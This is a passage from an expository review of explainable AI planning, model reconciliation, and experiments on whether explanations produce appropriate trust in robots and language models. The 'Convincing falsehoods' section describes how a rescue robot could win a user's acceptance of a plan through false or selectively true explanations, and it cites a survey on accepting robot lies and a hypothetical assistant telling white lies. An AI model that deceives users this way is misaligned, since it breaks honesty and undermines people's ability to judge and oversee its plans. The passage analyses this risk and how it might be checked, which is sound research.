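If the managers ask why the program heated only one room, it might answer that nobody was in the others. They could check this against the staff calendar, but the answer would pass even if the program had used only the thermometer and so had acted for a different reason. A proof that the program had met its target at the lowest cost would not reveal this mismatch. The disagreement calculation would also miss it, because this particular action was right and the calculation checks nothing else.

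If the program accurately reported that it had followed the thermometer, the managers would trust it less, even though the result was good. They should, because they must now decide whether to let it run the building next week. They could find out which reason it used by simulating the same week with people in a different room. If the program still heats the room with the thermometer, it got the right result for a bad reason.

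## Explaining a plan by correcting what the user believes

The rescuer hears people calling from a street, and his task may look wrong to him only because he does not know that another team has already reached them. A belief-desire-intention agent would explain the task from its own goals and beliefs, without considering which of them he already shares. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of explanation a "soliloquy". It proposes model reconciliation, in which the system compares its beliefs about the situation with the user's and corrects the user's beliefs until its plan looks best to the user too.

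### When a plan needs explaining

A planning model describes a task in a form that a program can search. It contains the facts that are true at the start, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, effects (the facts it makes true or false) and a cost, such as the minutes it takes.

A plan π is a sequence of actions. Its cost in a model M, written C(π, M), is the total cost of its actions if the plan reaches the goal, and infinite otherwise. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M, and π is a best plan in M if C(π, M) = C*(M).

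Let S be the system's model and U the user's model, which includes what the user believes the system can do. A plan needs explaining if it is best in S but not in U:

C(π, S) = C*(S), but C(π, U) > C*(U)

An explanation is a set E of corrections, each of which changes one detail of U to match S. The explanation is complete if the plan is best in the corrected model:

C(π, U + E) = C*(U + E)

A complete explanation may leave many of the user's other beliefs uncorrected. It is also contrastive, even if the user names no foil (an alternative plan to compare against), because in the corrected model the plan must be at least as good as every alternative.

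### A blocked corridor

Suppose a robot has to reach an injured man in a building damaged by an earthquake. The user is outside with an old map that shows three corridors. The robot has discovered that rubble blocks the short corridor, a locked door in the middle corridor has broken open, and the floor behind that door has collapsed.

| Corridor | Cost in the user's model | Cost in the robot's model |
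|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 minutes | Infinite (rubble) |
| Middle | Infinite (locked door) | Infinite (collapsed floor) |
| Long | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The robot takes the long corridor, which seems to the user to waste six minutes. A program searches for the smallest sufficient correction by trying the corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and working out the best plan after each change. Mentioning the door or the floor does not help, because the user would still expect the robot to take the short corridor. Mentioning the rubble makes the long corridor the best choice. "Rubble blocks the short corridor" is therefore the minimally complete explanation, meaning the complete explanation with the fewest corrections.

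The robot could also report every difference between the models. That explanation is always complete, but most of the corrections may be irrelevant. Reporting only the differences that concern the plan's actions would leave the robot with nothing to report here, because the user is already right about the long corridor.

Corrections can also concern how the robot works. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. Someone who does not know this might think tucking the arm is unnecessary and make the robot skip that step, which could cause it to fall over. The smallest correction is to tell them that the robot's arm must be tucked before it moves.

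### How a true fact can overturn an explanation

Suppose the user has learned about the rubble and accepts the robot's route through the long corridor. A firefighter then tells him that the door in the middle corridor is open. This is true, but the user does not know that the floor there has collapsed, so he now thinks the robot could get through in seven minutes.

| What the user has learned | Short | Middle | Long |
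|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | Infinite | 10 |
| Rubble | Infinite | Infinite | 10 |
| Rubble and open door | Infinite | 7 | 10 |
| Rubble and collapsed floor | Infinite | Infinite | 10 |
| All three changes | Infinite | Infinite | 10 |

A monotonic explanation prevents this. If D is the set of all the differences between the two models, an explanation E is monotonic when

C(π, U + E′) = C*(U + E′) for every E′ with E ⊆ E′ ⊆ D

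After a monotonic explanation, the plan remains best whatever further corrections the user receives. The smallest such explanation here includes the rubble and the floor. It can leave out the door, because an open door makes no difference if the floor behind it has collapsed.

The extra correction makes the explanation longer, but it is most useful when people work with a robot for a long time, because explaining one plan can otherwise undermine the explanation of an earlier one. Chakraborti and colleagues tested four block-stacking problems in which the two models differed in ten details. The minimally complete explanations needed two or three corrections, and the monotonic ones needed three to five. In four logistics problems with only five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so searching for the fewest corrections spared the user at most one.

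The search can also be slow, since n differences allow 2ⁿ corrected models and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one it examines. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A faster method checks a few signs that a plan is best instead of proving that it is, but the explanation may be incomplete. On two of the logistics problems, it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

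### Choosing the plan that the user expects

A robot can sometimes avoid the need for an explanation by doing roughly what the user expects. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) proposed that robots learn how people interpret their behaviour and use this to choose plans that people easily understand. Researchers call this explicable planning.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two approaches and demonstrated the result with a Fetch robot in a mock disaster. Rubble blocked the route that the supervisor expected. The robot's best plan used a passage opened by collapsed walls, and needed three corrections. It could instead clear the rubble from another corridor, which was more costly but needed only one. Their program chooses the plan and explanation that minimise

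|E| + α × [C(π, S) − C*(S)]

where |E| is the number of corrections and α sets how much an extra unit of plan cost matters. If α is zero, the robot chooses whatever plan needs the least explaining. If α is large enough, it chooses its best plan and the shortest explanation for it. The table shows average figures from the plans in a later user study.

| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost |
|---|---|---|
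| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the user | 0 | 16 |

For a problem with exactly these figures, the three scores would be 2.5, 1 + 3α and 10.5α. The robot would choose its best plan if α were above 0.5, the compromise if α were between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the user's expected plan if α were below that. At α = 0.5, one more correction adds as much to the score as two more units of cost.

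Giving up a little efficiency can make sense when communication is difficult, as it may be in a collapsed building. But the formula requires the plan only to be the best one in the user's corrected model and to work in the robot's. This is a serious disadvantage in a rescue, because the user may approve a slow route without knowing that a faster one exists, and their remaining false beliefs will make the next plan surprising too.

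Users also correct some of their own beliefs by watching the robot. If it drives through a corridor they thought was blocked, they can infer that the corridor is clear. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) uses this by planning for how an observer's beliefs change as the robot acts. In a simulated taxi task, its plan earned much more than an ordinary explicable plan and scored only slightly lower on the researchers' measure of explicability. The researchers also tested three kinds of plan on 60 people, 20 for each, and concluded that the new kind was more efficient and still explicable.

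### How people give and use these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, first asked whether people explain plans this way. They gave 22 participants 12 plans each and asked them to convince a teammate with a faulty map that each plan was correct and the best available. Participants did this by marking changes on the teammate's map. Twelve participants received no further instructions and mostly marked every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as necessary and mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

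Participants were more confident that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of the alternatives. People may therefore want to hear both that rubble blocks the short corridor and that the long one takes ten minutes.

In a second study, 27 people played the part of the commander outside the building. They saw 12 maps and judged whether the robot's plan for each was the best or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and five for each explanation they requested. Participants who asked for explanations usually judged the plans correctly, and most of them strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

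This is good evidence that people can understand corrections to a map, but weaker evidence that the corrections improve their judgement. The robot never proposed an impossible plan, and whenever it fully explained its best plan, the right answer was that the plan was the best. Someone who believed everything the robot said would therefore have done as well as someone who checked. The study also measured trust only by asking participants about it, so the increase might have been just as large for a worse robot.

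The number of corrections is also a poor measure of how useful an explanation is. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared contrastive explanations with complete ones for programs that had learned by trial and error. The contrastive explanations never did significantly better, even when they were much shorter.

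### When the system does not know what the user believes

The robot needs the user's model to find the smallest correction. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot had this model in the same format as its own. In the user studies, the researchers knew what participants believed about the building because they had supplied the map. A real commander may have heard things over the radio that the robot has no record of.

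One solution is an explanation that works for several possible users, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls a conformant explanation. Suppose the robot does not know whether the user has heard about the open door. Mentioning the rubble would be enough only if he has not, but mentioning the collapsed floor as well would work in both cases. The robot can handle some uncertainty by explaining more, but it still needs to know which beliefs are possible.

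The method also assumes the user can work out the best plan from his own model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that people are not perfectly rational but considers the explanations useful in many cases anyway. The problem appeared in the second study by Chakraborti and colleagues, where participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was already the best on their own map. Correcting the map could not have helped them in those cases, but comparing the routes might have.

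A user's question can also reveal what he believes. If he asks why a robot cannot pick up the green cup, he presumably thinks the robot knows there is one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a robot arm attached to a wheelchair. A language model identifies the object and action in the question, then searches the robot's data for a mismatch. The robot may not recognise cups at all, may not have seen this one, may not know how to pick it up, or may believe something else has to happen first. If the search finds no obstacle, the system tells the user that the action is possible.

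This system doesn't need a complete model of the user. However, it explains why the robot cannot do something, not why its plan is better than another, and the researchers leave explanations of best plans to future work. Language models can also make explanations conversational, as Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. Their system can in principle work with any method for explaining plans, though they tested it on explanations of conflicts between goals.

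### When the system's own model is wrong

Model reconciliation changes the user's beliefs to match the system's, even if the user was right. Suppose dust has caused the robot's sensors to detect rubble in the short corridor, which is actually clear. The robot would still report rubble. This explanation would be complete and also faithful, since the belief in rubble did determine the route. But it would replace the user's true belief with a false one and persuade them to accept a six-minute delay.

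It must therefore be possible for corrections to go in both directions. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account in which the user can correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. It separates what is true from what the agent knows, so it can represent an agent with false beliefs. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) starts a conversation when the user interrupts or the robot notices him behaving unexpectedly. But it assumes both sides' beliefs are incomplete but correct, so it would not handle imaginary rubble.

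The wheelchair robot lets users correct its false beliefs. For example, it might refuse to open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open. If the user replies that the drawer is closed, the robot changes its belief and can open the drawer. When the user mentions an object that the robot has not detected, another model searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

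Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 short episodes, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to find an object and 78.8 per cent of the failures caused by an unmet precondition. Its suggestions for finding a missing object were right 78.1 per cent of the time. Some errors came from names in the robot's data. For example, the language model sometimes mistook a kitchen cabinet labelled "ikea_bagganas" for a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised the share of precondition failures explained correctly to 92.4 per cent. A model that saw the camera image but had no access to the robot's beliefs did considerably worse on all three measures.

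The researchers have not yet tested whether the system helps users. One researcher and the language model that wrote the answers judged whether the answers were correct, although their judgments agreed closely. Accepting the user's correction is also risky, because if he is wrong about the drawer, the robot will adopt his mistake without checking. In the corridor, the robot and the user should settle their disagreement by looking at a camera image instead of assuming that either is right.

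### Convincing falsehoods

Chakraborti and colleagues exclude false explanations with a separate rule that every correction must match the system's own model, because the equation for a complete explanation does not rule them out. They note that a system without this rule could deceive people.

In the corridor example, the shortest true monotonic explanation has two corrections. But the robot could falsely claim that the long corridor takes only three minutes. In the user's model, the long corridor would then be faster than the short one (four minutes) and the middle one (seven minutes), so the robot's plan would look best whether or not he learned about the door. A program that searched for the shortest explanation and allowed false ones would choose this single false claim. The user would accept the plan, and the robot would arrive seven minutes later than he expected.

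Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a similar case in which a rescuer can explain a winding route to a teammate by reporting several piles of rubble or by falsely claiming that one door is blocked. They asked 147 people whether such a lie would be acceptable. Some participants considered a lie between two people, others a lie told by a robot, and others a lie told to a robot. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, and about 60 per cent approved when it was told to a robot. When they heard that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared except where the teammate was a robot. Participants were told in the question that the lie explained the plan more effectively, which may have encouraged them to agree.

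Lies may do more damage outside a single rescue. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that knows its user well and tells him white lies to make him eat healthily. The better a system models a person, the more easily it can find a falsehood he will accept. People who rely on its explanations therefore need a way to check them against evidence the system does not control.

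A system can also mislead with true statements. Suppose the floor of the middle corridor is sound and the robot could get through in seven minutes, but it takes the long corridor anyway. It tells the user only that rubble blocks the short corridor. He still thinks the middle door is locked, so he concludes that the long corridor is best. The statement is true and satisfies the equation for completeness, but the plan is three minutes slower than necessary.

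Requiring a monotonic explanation would prevent this, because the plan would have to remain best after every further correction, including the correction that the door is open. A plan that is not best in the system's model cannot have a monotonic explanation made of true corrections, because correcting every difference between the user's model and the system's would reveal a better plan. A user cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is monotonic, but an independent program with access to both models could check.

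## Whether explanations lead people to trust appropriately

A true explanation can still leave someone trusting the wrong system, as when a robot mentions only the rubble and its user approves a slow route. Winikoff's argument therefore depends partly on the claim that explanations lead people to trust good systems more and bad systems less. Researchers have run many experiments on explanation and trust, but a large share measured only how much people said they trusted a system.

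### What a test needs

An experiment on whether explanations lead people to trust software appropriately must include wrong orders as well as right ones. Suppose all the orders are right, and rescuers who receive explanations follow them more often than rescuers who don't. The explanations helped, but the same rescuers might also have followed wrong orders more often. The experiment must also measure what people do, because a rescuer can say he trusts the software and then search a different street.

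*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes one way to measure reliance. Each participant makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and may then change the decision.

| First decision | Advice | Participant keeps the decision | Participant changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

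If the AI's advice matches the participant's first decision, researchers cannot tell whether the participant relied on it, because the participant may already have agreed with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that little work has examined the objective measures of appropriate reliance.

Accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose people have to accept or reject a system's answers. Let r be the share of its answers that are right, a the share of right answers that people accept, and b the share of wrong answers that they accept. They judge correctly in this share of cases:

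ra + (1 − r)(1 − b)

If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, and explanations raise both the share of right answers people accept (a) and the share of wrong answers they accept (b) by ten percentage points, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. But the gap a − b, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, has not changed.

Winikoff's claim is about whole systems as well as single answers. To test it directly, researchers would have to give some people a good system and others a bad one, each with and without explanations. Many experiments instead use one system that is sometimes wrong. These experiments resemble the rescuer's problem of judging a single order, but they do not show whether he would stop using bad software.

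### Winikoff's pancake robot and rescue drone

Winikoff tested the effect of explanations in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. People recruited online read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and learned what the system did in each one. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, which leave out reasons that would have supported the alternative equally well, and a third received none.

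In one scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and does not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it does not have a mixer.

Winikoff received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who had failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers to a short question about trust did not match their answers to a longer set of questions. This left 104, or about 35 in each group. The 27 may have included some people whose trust changed between scenarios as well as people who answered carelessly.

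The table shows the median trust in each system, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper gives the medians for full explanations as 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one place, and the reverse in another. Winikoff probably swapped them by mistake, but full explanations come last either way.

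Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones in both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation, although Winikoff had expected both to.

He also asked participants whether the system had done what it should. In two scenarios, the spatula and the low battery, people who had received full explanations were less confident that it had than people who had received none. Participants preferred the full explanation in both scenarios when they compared the two kinds side by side. People may therefore prefer an explanation that makes them doubt a correct action.

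Winikoff suggests that the full explanations were too long or too complicated, but participants' ratings give this little support. In every scenario, those who received full explanations and those who received contrastive ones gave ratings for quality and level of detail that did not differ significantly.

A mistake in the materials may also have affected the results for the drone. In its last two scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanations cited a task of guiding the first responder. This gave attentive readers a good reason to trust the drone less, and the contrastive explanations did not mention that task. The mistake cannot explain the results for the pancake robot, whose explanations contained no such error.

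Participants' general trust in technology also correlated with their trust in the robot (0.52) and in the drone (0.38).

Both systems behaved well throughout, so more trust was always more appropriate. The study therefore cannot show whether the contrastive explanations would have raised trust just as much in a robot that behaved badly. It also could not measure reliance, because participants did not have to eat the pancakes or follow the drone.

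### Experiments before 2025

In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with various explanations, then tested how well they understood the system. Answers to "why" questions led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust, while "why not" answers led to poorer understanding, though people still performed adequately.

This is consistent with Winikoff's result, because a "why not" answer explains something the system did not do, while his contrastive answers explain what it did by comparing it with an alternative. He also cites a 2021 study of automated driving by Daniel Omeiza and three co-authors. In that study, contrastive explanations did not improve understanding significantly more than ordinary "why" explanations, but they helped people decide who was accountable for a collision or a near miss.

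In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people work with an AI that was about as accurate as they were and sometimes gave wrong advice. The advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly concludes from controlled studies that explanations can increase reliance without improving the joint performance of a person and an AI.

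By the end of 2023, researchers had not settled whether explanations even raise trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* describes the evidence as mixed or inconclusive.

### How large the average effect is

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies, mostly of AI systems that do not generate text. It found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, so explainability accounted for only about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation in trust. The results differed widely between studies, and sampling error could explain only about a fifth of the differences.

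Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. People who already like a system may also rate its explanations more highly, so part of the correlation may not be an effect of explanation. Atf and Lewis also counted both trust encouraged by selective information and trust based on all the relevant facts, so the correlation doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments that measured how often people made correct decisions. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means people did better with explanations.

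| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI advice alone, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI advice alone, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a random person given advice with explanations will outscore a random person given only the advice about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect. A random person given both will outscore one given no help about 64 per cent of the time, so most of the benefit came from the advice. The better studies found the smallest benefit from explanations, too small to distinguish from zero.

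A few unusual results accounted for most of the variation. When Haag removed five of them, the rest were fairly consistent and averaged 0.10, so the small average does not seem to come from large benefits in some experiments offsetting large harms in others. Benefits and harms could still cancel out within an experiment. If explanations raise the acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, and the system is wrong half the time, accuracy will not change.

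### Language models that argue for their answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured separately whether people accepted right answers and whether they accepted wrong ones. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

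Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw either the model's reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
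|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the reasoning text accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as for people who saw arguments for and against. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points.

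The study also reports false trust, its term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was lowest when participants saw arguments for and against, at 40.9 per cent, and highest when they saw no explanation, at 47.3 per cent.

Chance could account for many of these differences. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about five points, and the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about ten points. Even the largest improvement over showing nothing, 14.8 points, is about one and a half standard errors.

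Participants also said that 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning texts. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so the explanations that people rated best did not come from the process they were supposed to explain.

People accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the reasoning text helpful, compared with 36 per cent when they did not. But they judged fewer answers correctly when they found the text helpful, 56 per cent compared with 67 per cent.

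The best kind of explanation may depend on how often the model is wrong. The researchers deliberately made half the answers wrong, and people judged them slightly better with arguments for and against than with one-sided arguments. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, one-sided arguments would do better. People would judge about 72 per cent of answers correctly with them, compared with 67 per cent with arguments for and against. Someone who accepted every answer from this more accurate model would be right 95 per cent of the time, but would also accept all its mistakes, which matters most when a single mistake can be disastrous.

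Other recent experiments also found that explanations raise acceptance more reliably than they improve judgement. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who received a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Bo, Wan and Anderson tried several ways to improve reliance on language models, which reduced over-reliance but did not make reliance more appropriate. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer only weakly.

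The same problem appears with other kinds of AI. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations made them trust the AI's competence more and assign it more of the responsibility, and both changes encouraged over-reliance. But the explanations also directly reduced over-reliance, so a study that measured only the overall result could have missed both effects.

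### Explanations that expose a car's mistakes

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested explanations that sometimes revealed a fault. Thirty-nine people each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself and announced what it detected and why it acted.

On one ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal any mistakes. For example, the car called a pedestrian a "road user" and did not mention the colour of a traffic light. On the other two rides, the explanations were detailed. One of 22 was wrong on one ride, and 12 of 24 on the other. In the wrong explanations, the car might call a pedestrian a cyclist or report that a green light was off. The car drove correctly on every ride because the researchers had kept these mistakes from affecting its driving.

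| Explanations | Anxiety (1 to 7) | Felt safety (1 to 7) | Presses of a button for feeling confused, anxious or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.81 | 4.89 | 2.26 |
| Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | 2.79 | 4.93 | 1.64 |
| Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.93 | 3.86 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride where half the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides, and they pressed the button more often. According to the abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but the results do not support this. Passengers felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with detailed ones that were almost all correct.

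Omeiza and colleagues treat the anxiety as a possible drawback of transparency because the mistakes were harmless, but passengers had no way of knowing that. In Tempe, software that kept relabeling a woman crossing the road failed to predict her path. A passenger whose car mistakes pedestrians for cyclists has good reason to worry, even if the car has driven well for four minutes.

Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that explanations can lower trust in a worse system. Vague explanations could not have done so, because they would have sounded the same whether or not the car recognised pedestrians. However, the researchers measured passengers' anxiety and how safe they felt, not their trust, and passengers could not take control. The study therefore does not show whether they would have relied on the car less when they needed to.

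### Why the results conflict

Some explanations took much less effort to check than others. Passengers could check an explanation by looking out of the window. If the car announced a cyclist and they saw a pedestrian, they knew at once that something was wrong. Participants with an exam problem had to follow pages of mathematics in which any line could contain a mistake.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects over-reliance. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward. They found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task without help. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain.

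As a simplified example, suppose the disaster-relief software gives a wrong order one time in 20, following a wrong order wastes an hour, and checking the explanation always catches the mistake. Each check then saves an average of three minutes, so checking is worthwhile if it takes one minute but not if it takes ten. If the software improves and is wrong only one time in 100, even a one-minute check takes longer than the 36 seconds it saves on average. People may therefore have sensible reasons to stop checking good systems, and so miss the few mistakes that remain.

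**Prior knowledge.** In the exam experiment, people who said they could not solve a problem judged 47 per cent of the answers correctly with no explanation and 59 per cent with the reasoning text. For people who said they knew the answer, the figures were 80 per cent and 64 per cent. The second comparison is unreliable because the researchers had chosen participants who would rarely know the answer. Still, an explanation may distract people who can already judge the answer.

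*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* describes an earlier study in which Frank Kaptein and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. They speculated that people already knew the information in the explanations. This could also have happened with the pancake robot, whose full explanations repeatedly mentioned that it wanted to make pancakes.

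The effect of explanations may also depend on personality. Cau and Spano (2025) studied people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy thinking hard. When an AI was wrong and had little confidence in its answer, explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among those with a high need. Averaging over both groups could hide these effects.

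A longer explanation can contain more evidence but takes longer to read. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), a seminar report, gives the example of a navigation system that directs a car off the motorway and back on at the next opportunity because of an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer can find this reason in the log of traffic messages, but most drivers would need a symbol on the map or a short sentence.

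The shorter explanations in Winikoff's experiment did better than the long ones, but in the exam experiment, people told right answers from wrong ones slightly better with the full reasoning text than with its summary. A summary can leave out the line that contains the mistake. The best length probably depends on whether people need the detail to check the answer.

A short explanation helps only if it answers the question people have in mind. The pancake robot's short answer about its spatula may have been unpopular because it addressed the wrong foil, an alternative people weren't wondering about. An experiment that compares contrastive and full explanations therefore also tests whether the researchers guessed the right foil.

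### Whether bad explanations are to blame

Defenders of explanation can reply that the explanations in these experiments failed because they were bad. Some gave reasons for an answer without reporting how the system had reached it. Others were long or hard to check, or answered the wrong question. Winikoff concludes that poor or overly long explanations may reduce trust, and he recommends testing explanations with the people who will use them.

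The maze and driving experiments support this defence, because people responded to mistakes they could easily see. In Haag's comparison of explanation types, the effect relative to advice alone was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the answer. These differences were not significant. This is at most weak evidence against the defence, because each type can be faithful or unfaithful, and easy or hard to check. Haag could not compare how valid the explanations were, partly because most studies did not report it.

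Faithful explanations alone do not seem to be enough to make people trust appropriately. Winikoff's software derived the full explanations from the agents' goals and plans, and the mistaken reason affected only the drone. The full explanations still did not raise trust in the pancake robot, which deserved it. People also struggle to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single response found it equally trustworthy whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful.

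The defence also risks becoming true by definition. A working group at the 2019 seminar proposed that something counts as an explanation only if it makes a typical member of its audience understand. By this definition, a text that leaves drivers confused doesn't count even as a bad explanation. If researchers went further and called explanations good only when they produced appropriate trust, no experiment could show that good explanations fail to produce it.

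To avoid this, researchers would have to classify the explanations before they see how people respond. They could test faithfulness by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the system acts differently. They could estimate how hard an explanation is to check by timing other people as they verify it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) takes a similar approach to reasoning text about moral questions, varying its correctness and tone independently. This can show whether people respond to the reasoning or only to how confident it sounds.

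A direct test could use two versions of the disaster-relief software, one sound and one with streets missing from its map. Rescuers in a simulation would use one version and receive one of four kinds of message:

- an order with no explanation;
- an order with a faithful reason that is easy to check, such as the name of a team they can radio;
- an order with a faithful reason buried in a page of log data;
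- an order with a persuasive standard text that is the same for both versions.

The researchers would count how often rescuers followed right and wrong orders, and record whether they kept using the software when they had a choice. If the defence is right, faithful reasons that are easy to check will lead rescuers to rely more on the sound version and less on the faulty one. The log data and the standard text should help much less. If even the easily checked reasons make no difference, poor explanations are not the main problem.

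Such an experiment would have to be large. If rescuers follow about half the orders, researchers would need roughly 800 independent decisions for each combination of software and message to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an explanation widens the gap between reliance on sound and faulty software by ten percentage points. They would need more if each rescuer made several decisions, because decisions by the same person are not independent.
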